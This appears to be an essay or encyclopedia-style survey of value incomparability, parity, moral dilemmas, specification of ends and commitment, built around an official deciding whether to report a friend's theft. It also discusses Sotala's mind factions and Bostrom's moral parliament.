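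The same pattern appears in the choice between worlds A and B. If someone can say only that w, the weight of suffering, is between 5 and 15, A's value minus B's ranges from 400 to −400. If A gains 10 units of happiness, the difference ranges from 410 to −390, and the person still can't say which world is better. A would need more than 400 extra units to be better at every weight in the range. If the two worlds had been equally good, one extra unit would have made A better.

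Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds in some cases like Maya's, but she thinks the options are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

### Vagueness or incomparability

John Broome thinks "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. Raz holds that "law is better", "music is better" and "they are equally good" are all false (Constantinescu 2011, *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*), whereas Broome holds that it is indeterminate which of them is true.

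In the case of the two worlds, the vague reading allows every weight from 5 to 15 as a way of making "better" precise. A is better at a weight of 7, B is better at 12, and they are equal at 10. So the statement "A is better, or B is better, or they are equal" is true at every acceptable weight, even though none of its three parts is true at all of them. On Raz's reading, the whole statement is false. On both readings, small improvements will fail to settle which world is better, so the small-improvement argument cannot show which reading is correct.

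Broome's argument uses what he calls a "standard configuration". Piggins and Salles (2007) illustrate it with two job candidates, holding the quality of the first candidate's research fixed while varying his teaching. The first candidate is worse than the second if he teaches terribly and better if he teaches superbly. Neither seems better in a range between these extremes. The series of thefts, from the box of pens to the clinic's medicines, has the same structure.

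Broome then relies on a "collapsing principle". If it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y, because x has an advantage that y lacks. If Raz is right, then in the middle of the series it is definitely false that silence is better and definitely false that reporting is. The lower edge of this middle zone looks blurred, because no single pound seems to mark the point where silence stops being better. For a theft on that edge, it is false that reporting is better, since that is false even for the larger thefts in the middle. It is indeterminate, and so not false, that silence is better. The collapsing principle then implies that silence is better, so the edge is not blurred. A zone of definite incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that the zone is vague throughout.

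The collapsing principle is the weak point. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls it dubious, and it does seem to fail for some comparisons. Suppose that one athlete counts as better than another only if she is both faster and stronger. Ann is clearly faster than Beth, but whether she is stronger is borderline. It is then false that Beth is better, and indeterminate whether Ann is. The principle implies that Ann is definitely better, even though it is indeterminate whether she is stronger. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability, and builds a formal model that allows both. But Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vague reading without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

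One test for telling the readings apart is whether the person could settle the matter by stipulation. A fairground can decide that "tall enough" means 140 centimetres without getting wrong any fact about whether people near the line are tall. If "better" is merely vague, the official could likewise stipulate that loyalty comes first for thefts under £5,000. Most people in the official's position would feel that this dodged the question, which counts somewhat against vagueness. But the feeling may come from the stakes. A legal cut-off for adulthood, which can decide whether someone goes to prison, also feels arbitrary, though "adult" is plainly vague.

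Another test is how people respond to the claim that reporting is better. "No, it isn't" fits incomparability, while "in a way" fits vagueness. People torn over a real case may well give both answers. The dispute remains open, but on either view the official is not missing a fact about which option is better.

### Deriving a contradiction from a dilemma

A lack of ranking does not make every option wrong. If neither silence nor reporting is better, perhaps the official may do either. A genuine moral dilemma is harsher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

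According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel argued that because some sources of value cannot always be compared, conflicts between them may have no resolution, and dilemmas can arise. But dilemmas, if there are any, do not require incomparable values. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie decide which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, and it carries the same weight.

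Many philosophers have thought that dilemmas are impossible because a contradiction follows from them. Let A be standing by the friend and B be protecting the fund:

1. I ought to do A.
2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.
4. If I ought to do A and I ought to do B, then I ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle.)
5. So I ought to do both A and B.
6. If I ought to do something, then I can do it. ("Ought implies can.")
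7. So it is not the case that I ought to do both A and B.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions has to go.

| Philosophers | What they reject | Are dilemmas possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams (1965), van Fraassen (1973) | Agglomeration | Yes |
| Lemmon (1962), Trigg (1971) | "Ought implies can" | Yes |
| Conee (1982), Zimmerman (1996) | That lines 1 to 3 can all be true | No |

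Williams pointed out that people in a conflict think they ought to do each of two things, not that they ought to do both. Other practical judgements work this way too. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

But giving up agglomeration also blocks some reasonable inferences. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses the example of Smith, whose country requires him to fight in the army or do alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. It should follow that he ought to do alternative service, but standard systems can prove this only by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes to allow the combination only when the person can fulfil both. This preserves the inference for Smith, who can fulfil both of his obligations, and still avoids a contradiction for the official, who cannot.

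Even this restricted rule causes trouble if we say that the official ought to report and ought not to report. In standard systems, "the official ought to report" implies "the official ought to report or sing". The official can do that without reporting, so the rule lets us combine it with "the official ought not to report" and conclude that the official ought to sing. Williams's way of describing conflicts helps to block this inference. On that description, the official ought to be loyal and ought to protect the fund, and only the circumstances make these incompatible, so neither is the logical denial of the other.

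Bas van Fraassen made room for dilemmas partly because of his view of what logic is for. He opposed the thesis that what we ought to do is always whatever ranks best. As *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* reconstructs his argument, the logic of "ought" should not rest on a thesis that excludes tenable ethical positions, and this thesis excludes the tenable position that some conflicts are unresolvable. The argument is sound if that position is tenable, but opponents who accept the derivation above think it is contradictory and therefore untenable.

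### Consistent rules and unlucky circumstances

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a dilemma doesn't show that the rules behind it are inconsistent. In 1980 she proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer, for example, has to keep a client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when the client commits perjury, but they would never conflict in a world where clients told the truth. "Stand by your friends" and "protect public money" are consistent for the same reason, but "avoid all blood sports" and "go foxhunting" are not, because foxhunting is a blood sport in every possible world.

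Marcus was right that bad luck can make sensible rules conflict, but her test is easy to pass. Even positive and negative utilitarianism, which are rival accounts of what is good, pass it as rules of conduct, because we can imagine a world in which the happiest option always contains the least suffering. A lawyer with a lying client also gets little help from knowing that the duties would be compatible in other circumstances.

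A second derivation is a stronger argument against dilemmas, because its principles look harder to give up. The first principle is that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The second is that if I ought to do something, and doing it necessarily involves doing something else, then I ought to do the other thing too. If the official ought to protect the fund, and doing so necessarily involves failing the friend, then the official ought to fail the friend. But the official also ought not to fail the friend, so failing the friend is both obligatory and forbidden, which contradicts the first principle.

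Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the principle that if an act ought to be done, whatever it necessarily involves ought to happen too. There are independent reasons to doubt this principle. Someone can help a robbery victim only if there has been a robbery, but it does not follow that there ought to have been one. Williams found the principle in a similar derivation "less than compelling". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still regards the principle as basic, and says that if defenders' only reason to reject a principle is the dilemmas themselves, the two sides have reached a standoff.

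### Whether regret shows that the choice was wrong

Guilt might supply the missing reason. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she did not. If guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, then Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses, and her dilemma is real.

Opponents reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic may intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. Guilt differs from regret partly because it includes the belief that one has done wrong. Both sides agree that Sophie should feel something terrible, but insisting that she should feel guilt assumes that she did wrong.

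Strong feelings of guilt are also poor evidence of wrongdoing. The encyclopedia describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. Bill is not at fault, but we would find it chilling if he calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about. Wanting to make amends is not proof of wrongdoing either. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever they promised. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also grants that someone who did the right thing may owe an apology, and that some decisions would damage any sane person who had to make them.

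These replies show that regret doesn't prove there was a genuine dilemma. They don't refute Williams's more modest point, since they are all compatible with the losing claim still deserving a response. An official who reports the friend and later feels like a traitor may therefore have chosen correctly, and the feeling need not be a sign of confusion.

Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, makes a case for dilemmas that does not depend on regret. In one example, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from 20 people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a football player in front of it. Many people think the agent must divert the trolley but must not push the player, yet after decades of searching, philosophers have not agreed on a relevant difference between the cases. Killoren proposes that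 there is none, because in both cases the agent is obliged to save the 20 and also obliged not to kill the one.

This keeps both popular judgements but adds two unpopular ones, that diverting the trolley is forbidden and that pushing the player is required. Killoren does not regard the argument as decisive. He also argues that a complete ranking would not always prevent moral failure, because an agent with infinitely many options may have a better one available whatever they choose.

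### What the agent can do next

If there is no right answer, the official can stop looking for one, whereas if the official is ignorant of a moral fact, more thought might always help. The official can still rule out options that are worse in every respect, such as a report that exposes the friend but recovers no money. If the remaining options are merely unranked, choosing either is no mistake about which is better, though this leaves open what rules should govern a series of such choices. In a genuine dilemma, the official does wrong whichever option they choose.

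Someone who accepts this view may stop reasoning too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither does. Sartre's student, torn between staying with his mother and fighting Germany, might only have needed to estimate how useful he would be as a soldier. The official should at least find out what the friend intends to do about the money, and try the small-improvement test, before concluding that nothing can rank the options. If recovering an extra £10 would tip the balance, the options were close to equal and no deep conflict remains.

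Berlin advised softening conflicts that nobody can avoid. He recommended compromises and priorities that are "never final and absolute", and said the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. The official might report the theft but ask the court for leniency. Someone torn between positive and negative utilitarianism could likewise start by reducing the worst suffering, which both theories count as bad, but they would still not know how much happiness to give up to reduce it.

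On Williams's account, there is still something to do after the choice. An official who reports the friend can pay for a lawyer and look after the friend's children, while one who keeps silent can try to restore the money. Sometimes the lesson is to avoid such situations. Marcus similarly thought that people should arrange institutions so that conflicts arise less often. A rule against officials overseeing funds run by their friends would have prevented this conflict.

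## Filling in values and committing to them

Several philosophers think an official who cannot rank silence against reporting has better options than giving up one of the values or tossing a coin. Some hold that people can reason about their ends by working out what loyalty or the common good requires in the particular case. Others hold that people can commit to one of the options and thereby gain a reason to choose it.

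### Working out what an end requires

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, and in the early 1960s the philosopher Aurel Kolnai replied with a paper called "Deliberation Is of Ends". Kolnai, and David Wiggins after him, argued that people often have an end before they know what would count as achieving it. Wiggins contrasted someone who is cold and looks for a cloak with someone who wants an interesting holiday. The first person has a settled end and needs only something that will bring it about. The second has to decide what an interesting holiday would be, which they can't learn from timetables or price lists. Whatever they decide on will constitute achieving the end rather than cause it.

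In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) thinks that nearly all ends are indeterminate in this way. Parents who aim to spend quality time with their children have to decide what counts as quality time and how much is enough. People can also achieve an end more or less well. If I am cooking pasta for a cousin, adding truffles serves that end better but makes it harder to save money, which is another of my ends. Each end has its own ranking of the options, and Tenenbaum's theory contains no rule for weighing one ranking against another. Filling in an end therefore resolves a conflict only if it changes what the end requires.

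Henry Richardson developed the idea furthest. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents "specification" as an alternative both to deducing an answer from a rule and to means–end reasoning. In an earlier article he set out conditions for one norm to specify another. Roughly, they are:

- Any act that fully satisfies the new norm also satisfies the original one.
- The new norm adds content, such as who should act, when, how or for what purpose.
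- The added content is relevant to the original norm.

The official might specify "stand by your friends" as "stand by your friends by helping them put right what they have done". But "stand by your friends by shielding them from punishment" also meets the conditions. To choose between these, Richardson asks which fits best with everything else the person values and believes.

### Whether loyalty includes hiding a fraud

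One argument for including it is that loyalty is partial by nature. Most people would help an honest friend in trouble, so someone who stands by friends only when impartial justice allows it gives them little more than a decent stranger would.

But loyal people care how their friends' lives go, and a friend who keeps stealing will probably end up worse off than one who stops now. Friends also owe each other loyalty. By stealing from a fund that the official helps to look after, the friend risked the official's job and good name, and can hardly demand a lie to the auditor in return. Easier cases also show that loyalty already had limits before this theft. Few people think it requires helping a friend hide a murder, or allows reporting a friend for stealing a box of pens.

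These considerations support the view that loyalty does not require the official to help conceal the fraud. They give less support to the claim that loyalty permits reporting it to the authorities. An official who accepts all these considerations might conclude that loyalty means confronting the friend first, refusing to lie and staying in touch through whatever follows. The conflict is then smaller, because loyalty no longer requires covering up the fraud, but the official still has to decide whether to report it.

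Filling in a value can also make a conflict worse. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation that defends several ways of reasoning about ends, argues that learning what we really desire can show that two desires are incompatible, and that rationality then requires us to revise them. The official, for example, may have held both values comfortably for years because neither was definite enough to exclude the other. On reflection, they might then find that what they have always prized in friendship is that friends never turn each other in.

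### Dewey on the cost of an end

John Dewey thought that people should consider means while choosing their ends, because what it takes to reach an end is part of what they have to judge. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people then start burning down houses to get more. Dewey pointed out that burning down houses for roast pork would not be absurd if the pork's value had nothing to do with the means of obtaining it.

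Weber also said that an end may require unacceptable means, but he treated this as a reason to choose between the end and the means. For Dewey, discovering this is part of evaluating the end. An official who thinks of loyalty as keeping silent may learn that silence involves lying to the auditor, avoiding colleagues and watching people who depend on the fund go without. That kind of loyalty may then seem less worth having, and the official may start to look for another kind.

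As with Weber's account, one could object that such costs count only because the official's weights are already in place. The objection is partly right, since two officials could learn the same costs and respond differently, and Dewey offers no formula to show which is mistaken. But it depends on people having fixed weights before they know what their ends involve, and Dewey's account seems truer to how people come to care about things. He and James Tufts also distinguished a weak-willed person, who needs strength to act on a judgement, from a torn one, who is unsure how to reconcile competing values and needs reflection.

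### Specification or revision

A sceptic will say that an official who decides loyalty does not cover theft has given up part of that value and called the loss a discovery.

Richardson replies that the ends and norms we begin with are not "absolute", in the sense of covering every possible case. If "keep your friends' secrets" covered every possible secret, any exception would contradict it, and adding one would be a revision. But such norms need not be strictly universal, so a more definite version can leave some cases out without contradicting the original.

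He is right about most everyday norms. Parents who teach a child to keep promises do not mean the child to walk past an injured person to be on time for lunch. But if every norm leaves room for unstated exceptions, people can describe almost any betrayal as a specification. The requirement of relevance excludes some abuses, such as "stand by your friends unless it is expensive", since the expense has nothing to do with what loyalty is about. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, considers how secure the remaining link is between a norm and its specifications as part of examining whether the method gives ethical theories the stability it is meant to provide.

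The official can also test this by imagining the roles reversed, with the friend reporting the official for a similar theft. If the official would feel that the friend had behaved as a friend should, the new understanding of loyalty was probably part of the value all along. If the official would feel betrayed, the new understanding leaves out something the old one contained, and the official has revised the value. The test is fallible because people are bad at predicting their own feelings.

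Another worry is that specification is arbitrary. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose principles for medical ethics are widely used, recommend specification but warn that it can be arbitrary or biased, and that people may still have to balance one principle against another. Richardson thinks balancing is more arbitrary, because a person who says only that one duty feels weightier gives others nothing to discuss, whereas they can examine and dispute a specification. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he had already asked how people can avoid specifying ends arbitrarily, and drew his answer from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom. Still, more than one specification may fit a person's other beliefs. An official raised among people who never informed on each other could specify loyalty in a way that includes silence and fits everything else they believe.

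When specification works, it produces a ranking. If reporting is not disloyal, only the common good, of the two values, is at stake, and it favours reporting. Specification is also more likely than weighing to bring reconciliation, because the official no longer sees the report as a betrayal. It helps much less when someone is torn between positive and negative utilitarianism. Both theories are already exact about what counts, so changing either formula would produce a different theory. Someone with a vaguer concern for happiness and suffering has more to fill in, such as whether mild boredom counts as suffering.

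### Describing the options more finely

People can also fill in the details of their options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Dividing the orange" covered several acts, and one of them gives both people what they want.

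A single person with two values can be in a similar position. Suppose silence scores 6 for loyalty and 3 for the common good, while reporting scores 4 and 5. "Silence" covers the different things the official might do without making a report, and its scores are averages over them. The table shows two ways it might split into two equally weighted options.

| Option | Loyalty | Common good |
|---|---|---|
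| Silence, as first described | 6 | 3 |
| Reporting | 4 | 5 |
| **One possible split of silence** | | |
| Make the friend's repayment a condition of silence | 7 | 6 |
| Help the friend to cover up the theft | 5 | 0 |
| **Another possible split of silence** | | |
| Say nothing and carry on as before | 8 | 2 |
| Say nothing, end the friendship and guard the accounts | 4 | 4 |

Both splits preserve the original averages of 6 and 3. In the first, requiring repayment is better than every alternative on both values, so the official can choose it without deciding how much loyalty matters. In the second, saying nothing and carrying on is best for loyalty and reporting is best for the common good, so the conflict remains.

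We can check this by giving the common good a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and loyalty a weight of 1 − w. Before any split, silence is worth 6 − 3w and reporting is worth 4 + w, so silence is better if w is below 0.5. After the first split, the repayment option is worth 7 − w, which is more than 4 + w for every permitted weight. After the second split, carrying on as before is worth 8 − 6w, which is more than reporting is worth if w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. An official with a weight of 0.55 would therefore switch from reporting to silence, but one who had no idea of the weight still couldn't decide.

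London and Mohseni assume that agents do not expect a closer look at an option to make it better or worse on average. Refining an option in this way can still help, because the agent can then choose its best part instead of accepting the whole. If an act worth 6 turns out to consist equally of acts worth 8 and 4, the agent can choose the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that, for an agent whose values do not conflict, refining the best available option has a positive expected value, as long as it uses up nothing the agent values and might reveal parts that differ in value.

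Their theorem about conflicts is that describing the options more closely will, with positive probability, reveal one that is at least as good as every other on both values and strictly better on at least one. The theorem applies if the range of results the agent considers possible (the "support" of the agent's uncertainty) contains an open set in which some finer option dominates in this way. The official meets this condition if the possible results include the first split in the table and all splits sufficiently close to it, such as one in which a repayment option scores 6.9 and 5.8.

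The proof is short, because any probability distribution gives positive probability to an open set within its support. The theorem's substance is therefore mostly in its condition. London and Mohseni call the condition mild because they think it fails only when the agent is certain that no dominating option exists. But a positive probability may be as small as one in a million, and it is the agent's own probability, which may reflect wishful thinking. They also say that refinement may add options without revealing a dominating one. The theorem gives the official a reason to look more closely before sacrificing either value, but it doesn't guarantee that the official will find a dominating option.

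The finer options must also be things the agent can choose. The official can ask the friend to repay the money, but cannot choose whether the friend agrees. If the friend might refuse, "ask for repayment" is an option with uncertain results, and its scores must account for a possible refusal.

When the search succeeds, it ranks the options and so gives a basis for deciding, but London and Mohseni say it "bypasses rather than resolves" uncertainty about weights. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks some weighing is wrong, for example because they hold a Kantian theory that forbids putting a price on rational agents. But the search takes time. If each further refinement takes the same amount of time and brings smaller gains than the last, the best policy is to stop once the expected gain is no longer worth the time. An official facing an audit tomorrow may reach that point quickly. In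 the choice between worlds A and B, the person already knows every fact about both, so there is nothing left to refine.

### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that some conflicts remain after all such reflection, and that the person then simply has to choose. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he described a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. His mother was estranged from his father, who leaned towards collaboration. She lived alone with the student, and losing him too would have plunged her into despair. Staying would certainly help her, while his attempt to fight might achieve nothing, since he could be stuck in a camp in Spain or end up filling in forms at a desk.

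Sartre argued that no doctrine could settle the matter. Christianity requires people to love their neighbour, but the student's neighbour might be his mother or his fellow fighters. Kant's ethics forbids treating anyone merely as a means, but the student seems to do so whichever option he chooses. He could not rely on his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay with her only by staying. Asking for advice would not help, since he would choose an adviser whose answer he could guess. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose."

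Sartre's point about feelings directly challenges Hume, who expected a definite feeling to arise once someone knew all the facts. Sartre thinks the strength of the feeling is not settled until the person has acted. That goes too far, because people often know before they act that they love one person more than another. His view is more plausible in close cases, where a person's answer would change with their mood.

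Sartre also drew a more radical conclusion, that values depend on choice. Charles Taylor objected in the 1970s that this would remove the student's dilemma. If the claims of his mother and his country existed only because he chose them, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He is torn because he takes both claims to bind him whatever he chooses. Taylor's objection is convincing, but it is compatible with the more modest view that the claims are real and choice has a role only where they don't settle what to do.

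### Chang on parity and commitment

Ruth Chang holds a view of this kind. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she reads Sartre as saying that his student has no reasons before choosing. She thinks people facing hard choices have plenty of reasons, but that the reasons "run out" because the options are on a par. Parity is a fourth relation that she adds to better, worse and equally good.

To explain parity, she asks what the difference in value between two options is like. A bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them has a size and favours the sorbet. Two equally tasty desserts have a difference of zero. Sorbet and apple pie differ a good deal, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but the difference favours neither. For Chang, each relation calls for its own response:

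| Relation between two options | Difference in value | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Above zero, and favours one option | Choose the better option |
| Equally good | Zero | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | Above zero, but favours neither option | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | None | "Plump" for one, without guidance from reason |

She supports parity with the small-improvement argument, which defenders of vagueness and incomparability also accept in some form. Against vagueness, she argues that stipulating an answer to a hard choice only avoids the choice. Against incomparability, she argues that we choose between careers or homes as rational agents, and that reason still applies to these choices. Someone who thinks reason does not apply to them will not accept this argument.

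The official may wonder how anyone could know that silence and reporting are on a par. Chang answers that people need only be certain enough for the decision at hand, and that higher stakes require more certainty. A person on the way to work can dismiss a slight doubt about having left the kitchen light on, but not the same doubt about having left a baby in a hot car. By this standard, the official needs to be quite confident, because a mistake could harm many people.

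Chang thinks that once someone is confident that two options are on a par, they can create a reason to choose one of them. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts outside the will, from "will-based" reasons, which come from commitment. Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par for someone. If they commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, that excitement becomes a will-based reason to become a philosopher, in addition to any given reason it already supplied. They may then have most reason, all things considered, to choose philosophy. Another person in the same position could commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be mistaken.

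A commitment of this kind differs from a promise, which needs someone else to receive it and triggers a reason that a general norm already provides, such as "if you promise to do something, you have a reason to do it". Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* starts with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no general reason to pay for strangers' tickets, but you may have a reason to pay for Harry's if he is your friend or lover. On Chang's account, the commitment in a committed relationship is itself the source of such special reasons, without a prior norm to supply them.

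People can drift instead of committing, as when someone goes to law school because it is the safest course or will please their parents. Chang counts drifting as rational, since it does not go against people's given reasons, but thinks drifters give up a chance to shape who they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly speaks of creating oneself.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), a February interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang repeated that commitment creates will-based reasons when objective reasons run out, and said that drifting "would be a shame". She also applied the view to artificial intelligence, arguing that current systems force a ranking on options that are on a par. She thinks they should instead recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, because no machine can commit on a person's behalf. She compared relying on such systems to letting one's parents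 make every important decision, where the choices might not be bad but the life would be less one's own. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) criticises Chang for not saying which kinds of AI she means, and denies that arbitrary picking is wrong in every hard choice.

### Creating reasons at will

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create a reason by an act of will. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) calls the idea that commitment to an end provides a reason to take the means an illegitimate form of "bootstrapping". If it did, people could give themselves reasons to do things they would otherwise have no reason to do. Resolving to count the bricks in every house on the street, for example, would give someone a reason to start counting.

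Chang replies that given reasons limit what the will can do. A person can create reasons only when the options are already on a par, and counting bricks is not on a par with better ways to spend an afternoon. Nor can anyone create a reason to murder. She thinks this is an advantage over Kantian theories that make the will the only source of reasons, since those theories struggle to explain why people cannot will themselves reasons for atrocities. If the public's claim on the money outweighs the claims of friendship, the official cannot make silence the better choice by committing to the friend.

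This reply prevents the worst results, but it does not explain how an act of will adds a reason even among permissible options. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang concedes that such powers seem mysterious. She argues that norms, human interests and values cannot account for them, and that the explanation must be metaphysical. Elsewhere she compares commitment to stipulating the meaning of a word, an act that presupposes it can succeed. The comparison makes the idea easier to grasp, but a presupposition can be false, and critics doubt that reasons are up to us in the way the meaning of an invented word is.

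Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, raises a related problem for Chang, who allows people to undo a commitment a moment later if they can no longer stand behind it. This makes it unclear how a commitment binds anyone. An official who commits to honesty on Monday and to the friend on Tuesday seems to have failed at something, not just to have used the power to commit twice. Schaab proposes that committing means holding oneself accountable, which creates an obligation to oneself. That explains the failure better, but it raises the question of why people cannot release themselves from obligations they owe only to themselves.

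If all reasons rest on desires, there may be no special power to create reasons that needs explaining. Wang (2024) observes in *An internalist approach to hard choices* that, on this view, someone who resolves a hard choice by deliberating must come to desire one option more than the other. What Chang describes as creating a reason would then be a change in desire, and the question would be whether reasoning can produce that change.

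### Whether commitment is arbitrary

Tenenbaum asks how anyone could deliberate about which reasons to create. If given reasons showed that a person should commit to one career over another, that career would be better and the two would not be on a par. If created reasons showed it, the person would first have needed a basis for creating them. So commitment cannot rest on either kind of reason, and it starts to look as arbitrary as a coin toss.

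In a 2024 reply, which she summarises in *Selected Publications* on her website, Chang says that a hard choice is hard because it is difficult to put oneself behind an option, which is a task for the will and not for deliberation. She does not try to supply a further reason. On this view, neither a person who commits to an option nor one who tosses a coin has a prior reason that favours it, but the person who commits takes a stand for some feature of the option, such as the protection it gives to people who depend on the fund, and can act on that feature afterwards.

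This answers the charge that commitment is no different from a coin toss, but it does not show that tossing a coin would be a mistake. Chang holds that settling a hard choice by coin toss would be irrational, yet she counts drifting, or following the path of least resistance, as rational. It is hard to see why drifting should be better than tossing a coin. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024) instead permits picking but not plumping in hard choices, which it defines as choices between ultimate ends where the agent has no overall reason to prefer one option.

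Commitment reliably gives the official a decision, if the official acts on it. If Chang is right, it also gives a limited ranking, because the official now has more reason to choose one option. The given reasons are still on a par, though, and another official could commit the other way. Commitment is less certain to bring reconciliation. The losing claim is as strong as before, and Sotala worked every day on preventing human extinction and still felt torn. Chang could say that he had drifted into the work or had not fully put himself behind it. But if full commitment requires no longer feeling torn, the people who need it most may be unable to make it.

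### Choosing for the right reasons

Tenenbaum thinks people still have reason to deliberate when they know that neither option is better. His example is Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on early retirement and has always found that retiring and staying on were on a par. When she considers retiring early herself, she is practically certain that the same is true for her, but it would be bizarre for her to choose without thinking about it.

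He explains this with an idea from Kant, that acting rationally means choosing the right option for the right reasons. Suppose a menu offers an asparagus soup that is both tasty and healthy, a cheese soufflé that is tastier but unhealthy, and raw broccoli that is healthier but not tasty. Someone can sensibly order the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but someone who orders it only for the taste should have ordered the soufflé. Similarly, Mary might retire early to live near her family, unaware that a new policy would let her move there and keep her salary. Retiring was a permissible option, but not for that reason. Wanting time to write a novel might have been a good reason to retire.

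The official could make a similar mistake. Even if silence and reporting are both permissible, keeping quiet to spare the friend from prison is a poor choice if a voluntary confession would spare the friend just as well and also return the money. So besides knowing that neither option is better than the other, the official has to check whether a different option would serve the same purpose better.

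Tenenbaum accepts that choices create reasons in a more familiar sense than Chang's. People fill in their ends as they pursue them, and what they have already done affects what they have reason to do next. An official who reports the theft so that the fund can recover has a reason to help trace the money. If the official also means to remain a friend, the official will later have to decide what to say in court, how often to visit the prison and whether to help the friend find work afterwards. These decisions will settle much of what loyalty to this friend consists of.

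## Conflict as a struggle between parts of the mind

An official who has reported the theft and means to stand by the report may still feel like a traitor. In *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, Kaj Sotala explained such feelings by proposing that different brain modules generate different moral intuitions, and that an intrinsic conflict is a power struggle between these "mind factions". On this view, one part of the official's mind condemns the report as a betrayal, another condemns silence as complicity, and no higher part compares the two verdicts.

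On this view, settling a conflict means changing the balance of power between parts of the mind. Sotala's two remedies, persuasion and self-modification, would do this in different ways. A good argument gives the official a reason to think one option is better. If the official instead took a pill that dulled attachment to friends, the official would report the theft without distress, and so would reach both a decision and a reconciliation. But after a pill that dulled concern for the public, the official would not report the theft and would feel equally at peace, so neither pill shows which option is better.

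Sotala pointed out that anyone who knew which faction to remove would not need to remove it. But a person who doesn't know could still be sure that losing either one would be better than staying torn. Suppose the struggle is so exhausting that each value achieves only 0.2 on a scale from 0 (complete defeat) to 1 (complete success). Tossing a fair coin to decide which faction to remove would give each value an expected 0.5. The toss is therefore better in expectation by the standard of each value, even though the person has no idea which of them ought to win. But once the coin has landed, the losing value gives the person a reason not to go through with the removal, so the plan works only if they cannot back out.

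Sotala gave no experimental evidence for factions, and a simpler account is possible. Perhaps the mind has a single system that weighs loyalty against the common good, and the official feels torn because the two come out nearly equal. To tell these accounts apart, we need to know how a mind made of factions would choose.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered one model in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. To protect minorities, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, which gives them a reason to bargain even with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes always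 wins.

In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The parliament mostly serves the person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most questions in return for getting their way on those they consider most important. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

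In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) apply it to a diner called Kira, who divides her credence between four views. The table shows which dinners each view permits and Kira's total credence in the views that permit each dinner.

| Dinner | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates' welfare counts (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Eating pork is forbidden (20%) | Total |
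|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted | 30% |

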